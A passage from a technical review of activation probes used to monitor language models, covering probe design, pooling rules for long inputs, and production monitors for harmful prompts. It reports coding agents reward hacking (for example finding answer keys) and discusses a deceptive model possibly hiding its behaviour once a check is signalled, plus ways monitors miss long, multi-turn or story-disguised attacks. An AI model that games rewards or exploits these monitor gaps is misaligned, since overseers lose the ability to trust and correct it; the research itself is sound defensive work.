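(1 + k²) × a when b = −1, and (1 − k²) × a when b = 1

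With k = 1, the probe gives every example the same score when b changes, so it fails completely on data that differs from the training set in one irrelevant respect. With k = 0.3, the factor falls only from 1.09 to 0.91. Faint combinations may partly explain why linear probes transfer as well as they do.

Circular features are a different kind of exception. In some language models, the activations for the seven days of the week lie in order around a circle, and those for the twelve months do the same. The models use these circles. When experimenters moved an activation around the circle while a model was calculating which day falls two days after Monday, its answer changed to the one expected for the new position.

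Whether a linear probe can read a circular feature depends on what the probe is trained to predict. If day n of the week sits at the angle 2πn/7, its coordinates are the cosine and sine of that angle. A straight line can cut off any run of neighbouring points, so a linear probe can pick out Monday, or the weekend. It can't read off the day's number from 1 to 7, because its score would have to keep rising around the circle and still return to its starting value. Two linear probes, one trained to predict the cosine and the other the sine, would recover the position exactly. So when a linear probe fails on a circular feature, the investigator may need a better target rather than a more flexible probe.

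### Networks and polynomials

The most common non-linear probe is a neural network with one hidden layer, often called an MLP probe:

p = sigmoid(v·relu(Wh + a) + b)

The matrix W and the vector a produce weighted sums, relu replaces any negative sum with zero, and v and b turn the results into a score. Two hidden units are enough to separate the two positive clusters from the two negative ones. The first computes relu(x₁ + x₂) and the second computes relu(−x₁ − x₂). Their outputs add up to 2 for both positive clusters and 0 for both negative ones.

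A quadratic probe adds products of entries explicitly:

score = b + w·h + Σ qᵢⱼ hᵢ hⱼ

The sum runs over every pair of entries, including each entry paired with itself, so the probe needs many weights. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries and therefore about 8.4 million distinct pairs, each with its own weight.

A low-rank version avoids most of that cost. Instead of weighing every pair, it learns a small number of directions u₁ to u_R, squares the activation's position along each, and takes a weighted sum of the squares. In the four-cluster example, one direction would do, because (x₁ + x₂)² is 4 for the positive clusters and 0 for the negative ones. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extended the idea to higher powers. Their truncated polynomial probe has the score

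b + w·h + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·h)ᵏ

with k running from 2 to 5 and 64 directions for each power. These are the sizes of each design for activations with 4,096 entries:

| Probe | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Linear | 4,097 |
| Quadratic, 64 directions | 266,305 |
| Neural network, 256 hidden units | 1,049,089 |
| Polynomial up to the fifth power, 64 directions per power | 1,052,929 |
| Full quadratic | 8,394,753 |

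Oldfield and colleagues train the polynomial one power at a time. They fit an ordinary linear probe first, freeze it, fit the squared terms on top, freeze those, and so on. The probe therefore still works if evaluation stops after any power. A monitor can also compute the higher powers only for inputs where the lower ones give a probability near 0.5. On Gemma 3 27B, this cascade often did about as well as the full polynomial while using little more compute on average than a linear probe.

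A probe with a million parameters can fit chance patterns in its training data in far more ways than a linear probe can, so its training needs constraints, known as regularisation. Weight decay penalises large weights. Dropout switches off random hidden units at each training step, so that the network can't rely on any one of them. A smaller hidden layer or fewer directions limits what the probe can express, but too tight a limit removes the benefit of using a non-linear probe. With a single direction per power, the polynomial probe no longer reliably beat a linear one, and Oldfield and colleagues suggest using at least 32. They had about 87,000 labelled prompts and expect smaller datasets to need stronger regularisation.

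### Where the extra flexibility has paid off

Oldfield and colleagues compared the designs on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many written to evade detection. Each probe's input was a single vector, the average of a prompt's activations. The table gives F1 scores on the separate test set. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and is high only when both are high.

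| Model | Linear | Neural network | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

These gains are small compared with the difference between validation and test scores. Every probe scored about 10 to 13 points higher on validation prompts from the training set than on the test set. On Qwen3, validation data alone would also have overstated the benefit of the polynomial probe, which beat the linear probe by 1.85 points on the validation prompts but only 0.04 on the test set.

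The polynomial's advantage was clearer on unfamiliar data. The researchers trained the probes on WildGuardMix, using Gemma 3 27B, and then tested them on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts of which about 7% are toxic. The linear probe caught 78.7% of the toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the others, while the polynomial caught 82.2% and wrongly flagged 8.0%. Changing the linear probe's threshold could not close this gap, because reducing its false alarms to 8.0% could only lower the share of toxic prompts it caught. A neural network of the same size as the polynomial also beat the linear probe on both measures.

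In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a small network also clearly beat a linear probe at predicting a model's success, but the two kinds of probe often tie. They tied on the spatial relations that Tehenan and colleagues studied, and again in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), which gave models written descriptions of someone turning left or right several times in a room. Linear probes read the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers, but had trouble reading which way the person was facing afterwards.

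Yang and colleagues report that neural-network probes led them to the same conclusions as linear probes in preliminary tests. The second property, the final orientation, had seemed well suited to a non-linear probe. It is the sum of the turns, wrapped around at 360 degrees, which a weighted sum of the separate angles cannot compute. But the models answered questions about the final view poorly, which makes it more plausible that they had often failed to work out the orientation at all.

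Linear probes clearly outperformed non-linear ones in *Activations as Features* (Chi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of essay marking. The researchers gave language models school essays and trained probes to predict human graders' marks from the output of a single attention head at the last token. An attention head is one of the parallel units that make up the attention step. They trained each probe on essays about seven topics and tested it on an eighth. They measured agreement with the graders using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and which penalises large errors most.

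| Model | Linear | Neural network, 256 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.654 | 0.554 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.631 | 0.500 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.652 | 0.587 |

Chi and colleagues take the linear probe's advantage over the network as a sign that the models encode essay quality linearly. The linear probe's good score supports this, but the network's bad score does not add to the evidence. A network with a hidden layer can compute any function that a linear probe can, because relu(z) − relu(−z) = z, so if it does worse, it has overfitted or trained badly. The scores for separate traits also suggest this. On Qwen3 8B, the network nearly matched the linear probe for content (0.639 against 0.649) but fell far behind for organisation (0.296 against 0.590), which graders had marked in only half of the essay sets. The researchers also report no tuning of the network, and they used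 the test essays to pick the best head for both kinds of probe, so none of these scores is a fair estimate of performance on new essays.

If a non-linear probe performs worse than a linear probe on the same activations, that suggests a problem with how the non-linear probe was trained. An investigator should fix that problem before drawing conclusions from cases where both probes fail.

*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation* (Malik and ElSherief, 2026) trains a probe to detect a persona, such as answering in Chinese or using emojis, deletes the direction the probe uses, and repeats this on what remains until the probe is close to guessing. It then strengthens or weakens the deleted part of the activation to control the persona. Extracting the directions with a neural network gave about the same range of control as a linear probe for most of the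 six personas. The exception was the Chinese persona, which the network's directions were about 50% better at strengthening. These results measure how well the directions steer a model, not how well the probes detect a persona.

They also found that non-linear probes could still identify the persona after the procedure had removed what linear probes could find. So a linear probe performing at chance does not show that the information is gone, even if the probe worked well before the deletion.

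### Control tasks and memorisation

A non-linear probe that succeeds where a linear one failed may have found something that the model computed, or it may have learned to compute the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to test for the second possibility. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They also built a control task in which each word in the vocabulary has one randomly assigned label wherever it appears. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

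Hewitt and Liang call the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained a tenth of a point on the real task and over 21 points on the random one. Its high accuracy on parts of speech therefore shows little about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units removed much of the network's capacity to memorise and barely lowered accuracy on the real task, while dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting, did not improve selectivity. A second task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A network beat the simpler probe by 3.3 points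 on this task, but it was slightly more accurate on random labels than on the real ones.

Selectivity can also affect choices such as which layer to probe. Linear probes labelled parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from probes recognising individual words more easily there.

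More recent work adapts the control to the shortcuts a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position, so position cannot explain why a probe does better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

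A similar control for a deception probe would give each prompt template a random label. If the probe learns these labels easily, it can recognise templates, so a good score on familiar templates is weak evidence that it detects deception. Testing the probe only on templates left out of training is a simpler safeguard. Memorised labels help only with items that appear in both training and test data. The same limit applies to Hewitt and Liang's control task, where a probe can only guess the random label of a word it hasn't seen.

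### Information, and how easily a probe can reach it

Two objections to control tasks appeared soon afterwards. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that the random task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise each word's label and guess for unknown words, which makes it quite a different kind of problem from the linguistic task it is compared with.

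*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the other objection, that activations do contain information about the control task. They encode which word the model is reading, and the random label depends only on that word. The researchers tested a probe that adds a learned prompt, rather than a classifier, to the model. It was 74.5% accurate on random labels, less than 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. By that measure it was their least selective probe, but their other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. High accuracy on random labels can therefore reflect how plainly the activations encode word identity as well as how much the probe can memorise.

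The information-theoretic view also undercuts the idea that probing measures how much a model knows. In information theory, processing a text can't add information about it. If I(Y; X) is the information that X gives about a label Y, measured in bits, then

I(Y; activation) ≤ I(Y; text)

Pimentel and colleagues assume that a model's layers lose no information about the input. A perfect probe would then extract exactly as much about grammar, or truth, from the activations as from the raw text, whether or not the model had been trained. On this view, the most accurate probe gives the closest estimate of that information, so there is no reason to prefer a simple probe for estimating it, but the amount of information has little to do with what the model has learned.

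A trained model changes how easy the information is to extract. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this as the number of bits needed to send the labels when the sender and receiver already have the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in batches, and after each batch both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to send.

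Encoding 1,000 labels split evenly between two classes takes 1,000 bits without a probe. If a probe guesses the first 100 labels and then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the first 100 take 1 bit each and the other 900 take 0.152 bits each, for a total of about 237 bits. A second probe that needs 800 examples to reach the same level takes about 830 bits. Both probes end with the same accuracy, but the second had to learn much more from the labels. Description length shows this difference without a task with random labels, and Voita and Titov argue that researchers who use it don't need to tune the probe to be selective.

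Usable information measures how far the best probe in a chosen family can use the activations to reduce its average loss below that of the best constant guess. In the four-cluster example, the best linear probe outputs 0.5 everywhere, so the activations contain no usable information for linear probes, but they contain one bit for quadratic probes. Unlike ordinary information, usable information can grow from layer to layer, because a layer can compute the product of two entries and represent it as a direction. If a linear probe fails at layer 5 and succeeds at layer 15, the information usable by linear probes has grown between those layers, even if a perfect probe could have read the property at both.

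### When the map can do anything

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that an intervention does not settle whether a model uses what a non-linear probe has found if the intervention method can use any non-linear map.

In a standard test of whether a network follows a proposed algorithm, researchers first choose a reversible map that converts an activation into new coordinates, and reserve some of these for a variable in the algorithm. They then run the network on two inputs, replace the reserved coordinates in the first run with those from the second, convert back, and let the first run finish. If the algorithm is right, the output should change as though only that variable had changed. The score is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. The map is usually linear, in effect a rotation.

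The theorem is that unrestricted maps can perfectly match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. It assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. The network also needs enough room to line up its layers with the algorithm's steps. A map can then recover the whole input from an activation, run the algorithm itself, and write in an activation that produces the required answer. Every swap therefore succeeds, regardless of how the network itself solves the task.

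The experiments went further than the theorem by using networks that cannot do the task. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, so the correct next word is the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of small language models, and found non-linear maps that scored 100% on untrained models with random weights.

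The largest of these models, with 410 million parameters, could do the task only after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, including before the first step. Linear maps scored almost perfectly only on the fully trained model, and their scores followed the model's actual ability much more closely than the non-linear map's did.

The non-linear maps failed one test, which also detects probes that memorise. They scored low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data and apply it to new cases.

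The Othello experiments had more support than a successful intervention, because their non-linear probe had only one hidden layer and failed on an untrained network. A claim that a model uses a non-linearly stored variable now needs checks like these. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more believable, but admit they can't give a formal reason. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn a little of the task.

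### For and against simple probes

The best argument for simple probes is that they are less able to compute something the model hasn't yet computed. Suppose a prompt asks for 17 + 25, and an early activation encodes both numbers but not their sum. A large enough network trained as a probe on many such prompts could learn to add, and would output 42 several layers before the model computed it. Testing on held-out examples would not reveal this, because the probe would add those numbers correctly too. A linear probe could produce the sum early only if the sum were a weighted sum of the activation's entries, which it might be if the model stored each number's size along a direction. A better check than held-out data is to run the same probe on an untrained network or on the earliest layers.

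Simple probes also need fewer labels, which often decides the choice of probe for properties such as deception, where trustworthy examples are scarce. They are easier to train well. In the essay-marking study, the networks performed worse than linear probes even with plenty of training data.

The argument for non-linear probes is that there is no special reason to expect models to store information linearly. Each transformer layer contains a neural network far larger than most probes, so the next layer could in principle compute whatever a probe with a modest hidden layer can read from the residual stream. Limiting probes to weighted sums would then miss information that the model could easily use. Linear probes can also memorise, as Hewitt and Liang's did when they learned 71% of the random labels, out of 45 possibilities.

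Sutter and colleagues observe that the probing literature never settled this trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. There may be no general answer, because people use probes for two different purposes. To support a claim about how a model represents something, it makes sense to start with a linear probe, enlarge it gradually, and report the score at every size. If a probe with ten hidden units can read a property, the model is much more likely to have computed that property itself than if the probe needs a thousand. For a monitor that has to catch harmful prompts, it doesn't matter whether the model or the probe completes the calculation. The polynomial probe's result on ToxicChat is a good reason to use it for monitoring, though the near-tie on Qwen3 is a good reason to test it on new data first.

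## Probes that read many tokens

The polynomial and neural-network probes that Oldfield and colleagues tested all took the average of a prompt's activations as input. If only a few tokens reveal an attack, averaging can dilute their signal, leaving little for even a more flexible classifier to detect. A probe for whole texts therefore needs a good rule for combining tokens, called a pooling rule, as well as a good classifier. With a bad pooling rule, it can fail even when a linear probe would separate the individual tokens perfectly.

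### Mean, maximum and attention pooling

Let h₁ to hₙ be the activations for a text's n tokens at one layer. Mean pooling scores every token and averages the scores:

score = (1/n) Σₜ w·hₜ

For a linear probe, this equals the score of the average activation. Maximum pooling keeps only the highest score:

score = maxₜ w·hₜ

Attention pooling learns two directions. The direction q determines how much each token counts, and v determines what it contributes:

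aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

score = Σₜ aₜ (v·hₜ)

The first line is the softmax function, which turns the numbers q·hₜ into positive weights that add up to 1. Many attention probes have several heads, each with its own q and v, and add up the heads' outputs.

An attention probe's score is a weighted sum of the tokens' values, v·h. Each value is linear in its token's activation, but the score is not linear in the activations because the weights depend on them too. Suppose a text has two tokens, and q·h and v·h are both 1 for the first and both 0 for the second. The score is 0.73. Doubling both activations would double a linear score to 1.46, but it raises the attention score to 1.76 because the first token also gains weight.

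An attention probe can run while the model is still writing, without storing earlier activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* gives the update for each new token:

new score = old score + β × (v·h − old score)

Here β is the new token's share of all the weight so far. The probe needs to store only the current score and the running total of the weights for each head.

### Dilution and false alarms

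Suppose one token in a text scores 5 and the other 999 score 0. The mean is 0.005 and the maximum is 5. In practice the other tokens' scores vary, and a little random variation can easily hide a difference of 0.005 in the mean.

Maximum pooling avoids this dilution at the cost of more false alarms. If each token in a harmless text has a 0.1% chance of scoring above the threshold, and the tokens are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 does so is

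1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The probe would flag 63% of harmless texts of this length. To flag only 1%, it would need a false alarm rate of about one token in 100,000. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar activations, so the share of harmless texts flagged should rise more slowly with length than this calculation implies, but it still rises.

Attention pooling can also dilute the signal. Suppose q·h is 8 for the token that scores 5 and 0 for all the others. Among 1,000 tokens, that token gets 75% of the weight and the text scores 3.7. Among a million, it gets 0.3% of the weight and the text scores 0.015. To keep half the weight among n tokens, its q·h must exceed the others' by about ln(n), which is 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 13.8 for a million. A probe trained on short texts can do well in training without learning the larger gap.

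A common compromise is to average the scores within short windows and take the highest average. With a window of ten tokens, a single score of 5 among zeros averages 0.5, while ten in a row average 5. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) train linear probes on such sliding averages so that a whole exchange isn't flagged because of one stray token. They used such a probe at Anthropic as the first stage of a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a language-model classifier. In a trial on production traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions.

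### Where the evidence sits in the text

McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules for detecting high-stakes conversations. Attention did best on their development data, closely followed by mean pooling and a rule that weights each token by its own score. Probes that read only the last token did consistently badly. The two rules based on maxima came close to the best rules only on a set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may have revealed the stakes. Mean pooling was strongest when training data was scarce, since it has no weights to learn for choosing tokens.

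Bajwa and Poesio found the same pattern for stakes on a smaller model. On unfamiliar conversations, probes that used all the tokens had AUROCs between 0.737 and 0.774, compared with about 0.69 for probes on the last token. For sycophancy, the last token worked best and the two mean-pooled probes did worst. But the attention probe nearly matched the best last-token probe on held-out replies (0.974 against 0.976). In one example, it put 38% of its weight on the word that repeated the user's mistake. So attention pooling can be a reasonable choice when an investigator doesn't know which tokens contain the evidence.

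Averaging activations over tokens can only do harm when the texts being compared differ just at the last token. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses probes to compare two copies of a claim, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". An activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the two copies have identical activations up to the last token. Averaging divides the difference at that token by the number of tokens in the text, which shrinks the signal most for long claims. Reading only the final token raised the AUROC of difference-of-means probes by 0.022, with the largest gain on a dataset of long claims, but made no difference to the AUROC of logistic regression.

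Maximum pooling can work better on learned features than on raw activations. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) detected false answers by taking the maximum of each activation entry across all tokens and passing the resulting vector to a small network. This did worse than averaging in nine of twelve combinations of model and dataset. A single entry of a raw activation usually has no clear meaning, and the pooled vector mixes entries from different tokens. When the researchers first converted each activation into 256 learned features and then took the maximum of each feature, maximum pooling beat averaging in all twelve. For Llama 3.3 70B on trivia questions, pooling after the conversion instead of before it raised the AUROC of maximum pooling from 0.880 to 0.937, while averaging stayed at about 0.91 in either order.

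On answers with a median length of about 740 tokens, a last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.623 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.759 for mean pooling and 0.783 for maximum pooling. On the 70B model, mean and maximum pooling both scored 0.739. Maximum pooling may have had only a small advantage over mean pooling because an answer counted as false only if at least 10% of the names and other entities checked in it were unsupported. Errors that common are often spread over many tokens, so averaging dilutes them less.

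Learned attention doesn't always help either. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested it for predicting the labels of a safety classifier, and it did consistently worse than a linear probe with mean pooling. This was partly because one class was much rarer than the other, so the probe had few examples for learning which tokens mattered. Balancing the classes helped substantially but did not close the gap.

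### From short prompts to a million tokens

The largest published test of pooling on long inputs is *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by researchers at Google DeepMind. They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained their main probes on about 3,200 prompts and conversations, almost all short, and tested the probes on much longer prompts. The long harmless prompts combined ordinary coding requests with entire code repositories and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made long harmful prompts by placing a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

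All the probes read a layer halfway through the model. All except the linear probes first passed each token's activation through the same small neural network. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. They chose each probe's threshold using short validation prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

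They compared these pooling rules:

- Mean pooling of a linear probe's scores.
- The highest value of a moving average of those scores.
- Attention pooling.
- MultiMax, which takes the highest value of v·h in each head and adds up the heads.
- Rolling attention, which computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

Rolling attention limits dilution because the weights are rescaled within each window, so tokens elsewhere in the text can't reduce them.

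The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, starting from an attention probe. The winning design keeps both the highest and the lowest value of each learned feature. The final version was trained only on short prompts, but long prompts influenced its design because AlphaEvolve could measure errors on some of them during its search.

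| Reader | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Short attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 2.53% |
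| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to classify | 13.4% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 2.21% |

The linear probe caught most short attacks and almost no long ones, as expected from dilution. The plain attention probe had nearly the same problem. (According to the paper's text, attention probes raise too many alarms on long prompts, but in its results they raise too few.) Rules based on maxima caught nearly all the long attacks but raised more false alarms. MultiMax's false alarm rate on long prompts rose to 82% when the researchers gave it 20 heads, probably because each extra head gives a harmless token another chance to score highly.

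These error rates all depend on thresholds that the researchers chose using short prompts. The attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts, so a lower threshold for long inputs might recover some of the attacks it missed. Without an AUROC for long prompts alone, it's hard to tell how much of the failure comes from a shift in scores and how much from a loss of signal.

Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but took 22 times the resources. Activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in accelerator memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. Rolling attention came close to the same weighted error without the extra resources. Its results and AlphaEvolve's were too similar to say which was better.

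The plain attention probe may be enough when the training and test data are alike. On ordinary classification datasets whose training and test data came from the same source, it and AlphaEvolve's design both had a median AUROC of about 0.98 with Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.95 for logistic regression. Attention probes have also beaten linear ones at predicting a model's answer from its chain of thought.

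In the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both have a lower weighted error than any probe, although the paper also describes one of its probes as better than every language model tested. If a missed attack counts a fifth as much, the two best rolling attention probes come out ahead, with errors of 0.87% and 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. But with those weights, the plain attention probe ties with Pro even though it misses 92% of long attacks. A single weighted score can hide a failure this large, so a developer choosing a monitor should look at each kind of error separately.

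### Pairing a probe with a language model

The best argument for the probes is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* therefore pairs the two. The probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those above an upper one, and a language model decides the rest. One pairing with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving, because the confidence intervals overlap for most of the settings compared and the researchers chose the best settings using test data.

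McKenzie and colleagues found that pairing a probe with a language model can help even when the language model is the weaker classifier. They sent the prompts that scored closest to the probe's median to a language model and averaged the two scores. The average was more accurate than either method alone, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. But pairing can't correct the probe's confident errors. If dilution gives a long attack a very low score, the attack is treated as safe without being sent to the language model.

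Changing the pooling rule left several problems unsolved. The rolling attention probe that the Google DeepMind researchers chose for further tests missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation. It also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% when prompted to classify the same attacks. The researchers say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. They also tested only prompts, not the model's replies. The work still informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

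### Detecting reward hacking in long agent runs

Coding agents also produce long texts in which the important evidence may be brief. Developers want to catch reward hacking, where an agent scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted, for example by finding the answer key. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied this behaviour in three leading open models: Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. On three agent benchmarks, between 50% and 96% of runs contained reward hacking.

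The researchers took a difference of means over simple synthetic code examples to find a direction in the activations that accompanies the behaviour. To check what the direction represents, they searched internet text for passages that activate it strongly. One passage describes computers designed to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use, and another describes an image-translation system that cheated by hiding information in its output. Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacking missed by language-model monitors that read the agent's reasoning.

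Those passages suggest that the direction is related to cheating, but they are texts about cheating rather than cases of a model cheating, so a probe that detects only the topic would respond to them too. The definition of reward hacking is also broad enough to include recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, which an agent may write down openly. In those cases a probe could rely on the revealing text, as deception probes often do. The hacks that text monitors missed are therefore the best evidence that the probes add something to text monitoring.

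Hacking was very common in these runs, so if the same probe monitored agents that rarely hack, a much larger share of its alarms would be false.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) also reports that difference-of-means probes detect reward hacking easily. The researchers reduced hacking by adjusting the activation along the probe's direction when it passed a threshold, which is evidence that the direction affects what the model does. The method also worked on tasks in ordinary language, although they found the directions in coding tasks. They have not yet tested it on models trained to evade probes.

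*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) uses a harder test of generalisation. It trains a monitor on activations from two models, one fine-tuned only on harmless examples and the other only on reward hacking. It then tests the monitor on other models, whose fine-tuning data contained between 5% and 90% hacking examples.

### Asking a question before reading the activations

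Adding a question after the text can make the model's attention gather the evidence relevant to the question into one token, so a probe doesn't need to combine activations from the whole text. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) add a question such as whether the text contains violence. A linear probe then reads the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer "Yes" or "No". They call this prompted probing.

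The OpenAI researchers used a version of GPT-4o and tested four tasks: detecting harassment, detecting violence, telling whether the model's answers to hard factual questions were correct, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Adding the question worked better than an ordinary last-token probe, especially with few labelled examples. With plenty of labels, the other probes caught up, including those that used sparse autoencoder features.

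Using the model's answer instead of a probe needs no labels, and it was a strong baseline. Probes could beat it with enough training data, and they did so by a wide margin at detecting wrong factual answers. Combining the model's answer with the prompted probe's score did not substantially improve on the better of the two.

Prompted probes also generalized fairly well to unfamiliar data. Tillman and Mossing trained probes for harassment and violence on English text and tested them on other languages. They also trained probes for both on one conversation format and tested them on another. Among probes that did equally well on familiar data, the prompted ones matched or beat the ordinary ones on unfamiliar data in all four comparisons.

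The main drawback of prompted probing is that it saves much less computation than an ordinary probe, because the model has to read the text again with the question attached. Putting the question at the end reduces the extra computation when there are many properties to check, because the model can process the text once and then only the short question for each property. Putting a question before the text as well worked slightly better, but the model then had to reread everything for each property. The researchers did not compare prompted probing with fine-tuning a separate classifier, but they mention that a much smaller model, fine-tuned on more data, matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence.

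A prompted probe can also score well even if the model never represented the property while writing the text, because the added question may be what leads the model to work out the answer. That is fine for a content filter, but it is a serious problem for an investigator who wants to know whether a model was aware that its answer was false.

The question could also warn a deceptive model that someone is checking its output. Tillman and Mossing point out that the model might then help to hide the behaviour, whereas an ordinary probe adds nothing to the prompt that could trigger this. They take the good results on factual errors as a sign that this concealment is not yet a problem, but they did not test a model with a strong incentive to hide anything. The failure of the "Did you lie?" detector under a shared persona prompt also shows that a probe can still learn the wrong cue when a question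 is added.

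## Sparse autoencoder features and vocabulary lenses

Every probe described so far learns from labelled examples of the property it should detect, which researchers can't collect for a property nobody has thought of. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and vocabulary lenses don't need such examples. Researchers build one for each layer from ordinary text and can then apply it to any activation from that layer. They can inspect the results before deciding which properties to look for.

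### How a sparse autoencoder works

While a linear probe learns one direction, an SAE learns a dictionary of many thousands and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. SAEs are based on the idea that a model can represent far more concepts than an activation has entries, but only a few matter for any one token.

The encoder first computes a strength for every direction in the dictionary:

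f = relu(W h + b)

Each entry of f is a feature, and relu sets the negative ones to zero. Some SAEs, known as TopK SAEs, then keep only the k largest features and set the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining feature by its direction d and adds up the results, plus a constant vector c:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to reduce

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

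The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. A TopK SAE doesn't need the penalty because it limits the number of active features directly. Tillman and Mossing's TopK SAE for GPT-4o had about 512,000 features and kept 64 of them active per token. They trained it on 136 billion tokens of general text and then 7.7 billion tokens of conversations.

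The features come without labels, so researchers usually work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, or by asking a language model to do so.

An SAE probe is a small classifier that takes SAE features as input instead of the raw activation. To classify a whole text, Tillman and Mossing took each feature's highest value across all tokens, kept the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them. This step still needs labels, but researchers hoped it would need fewer than a probe on raw activations, and that a classifier built from a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up an accidental cue.

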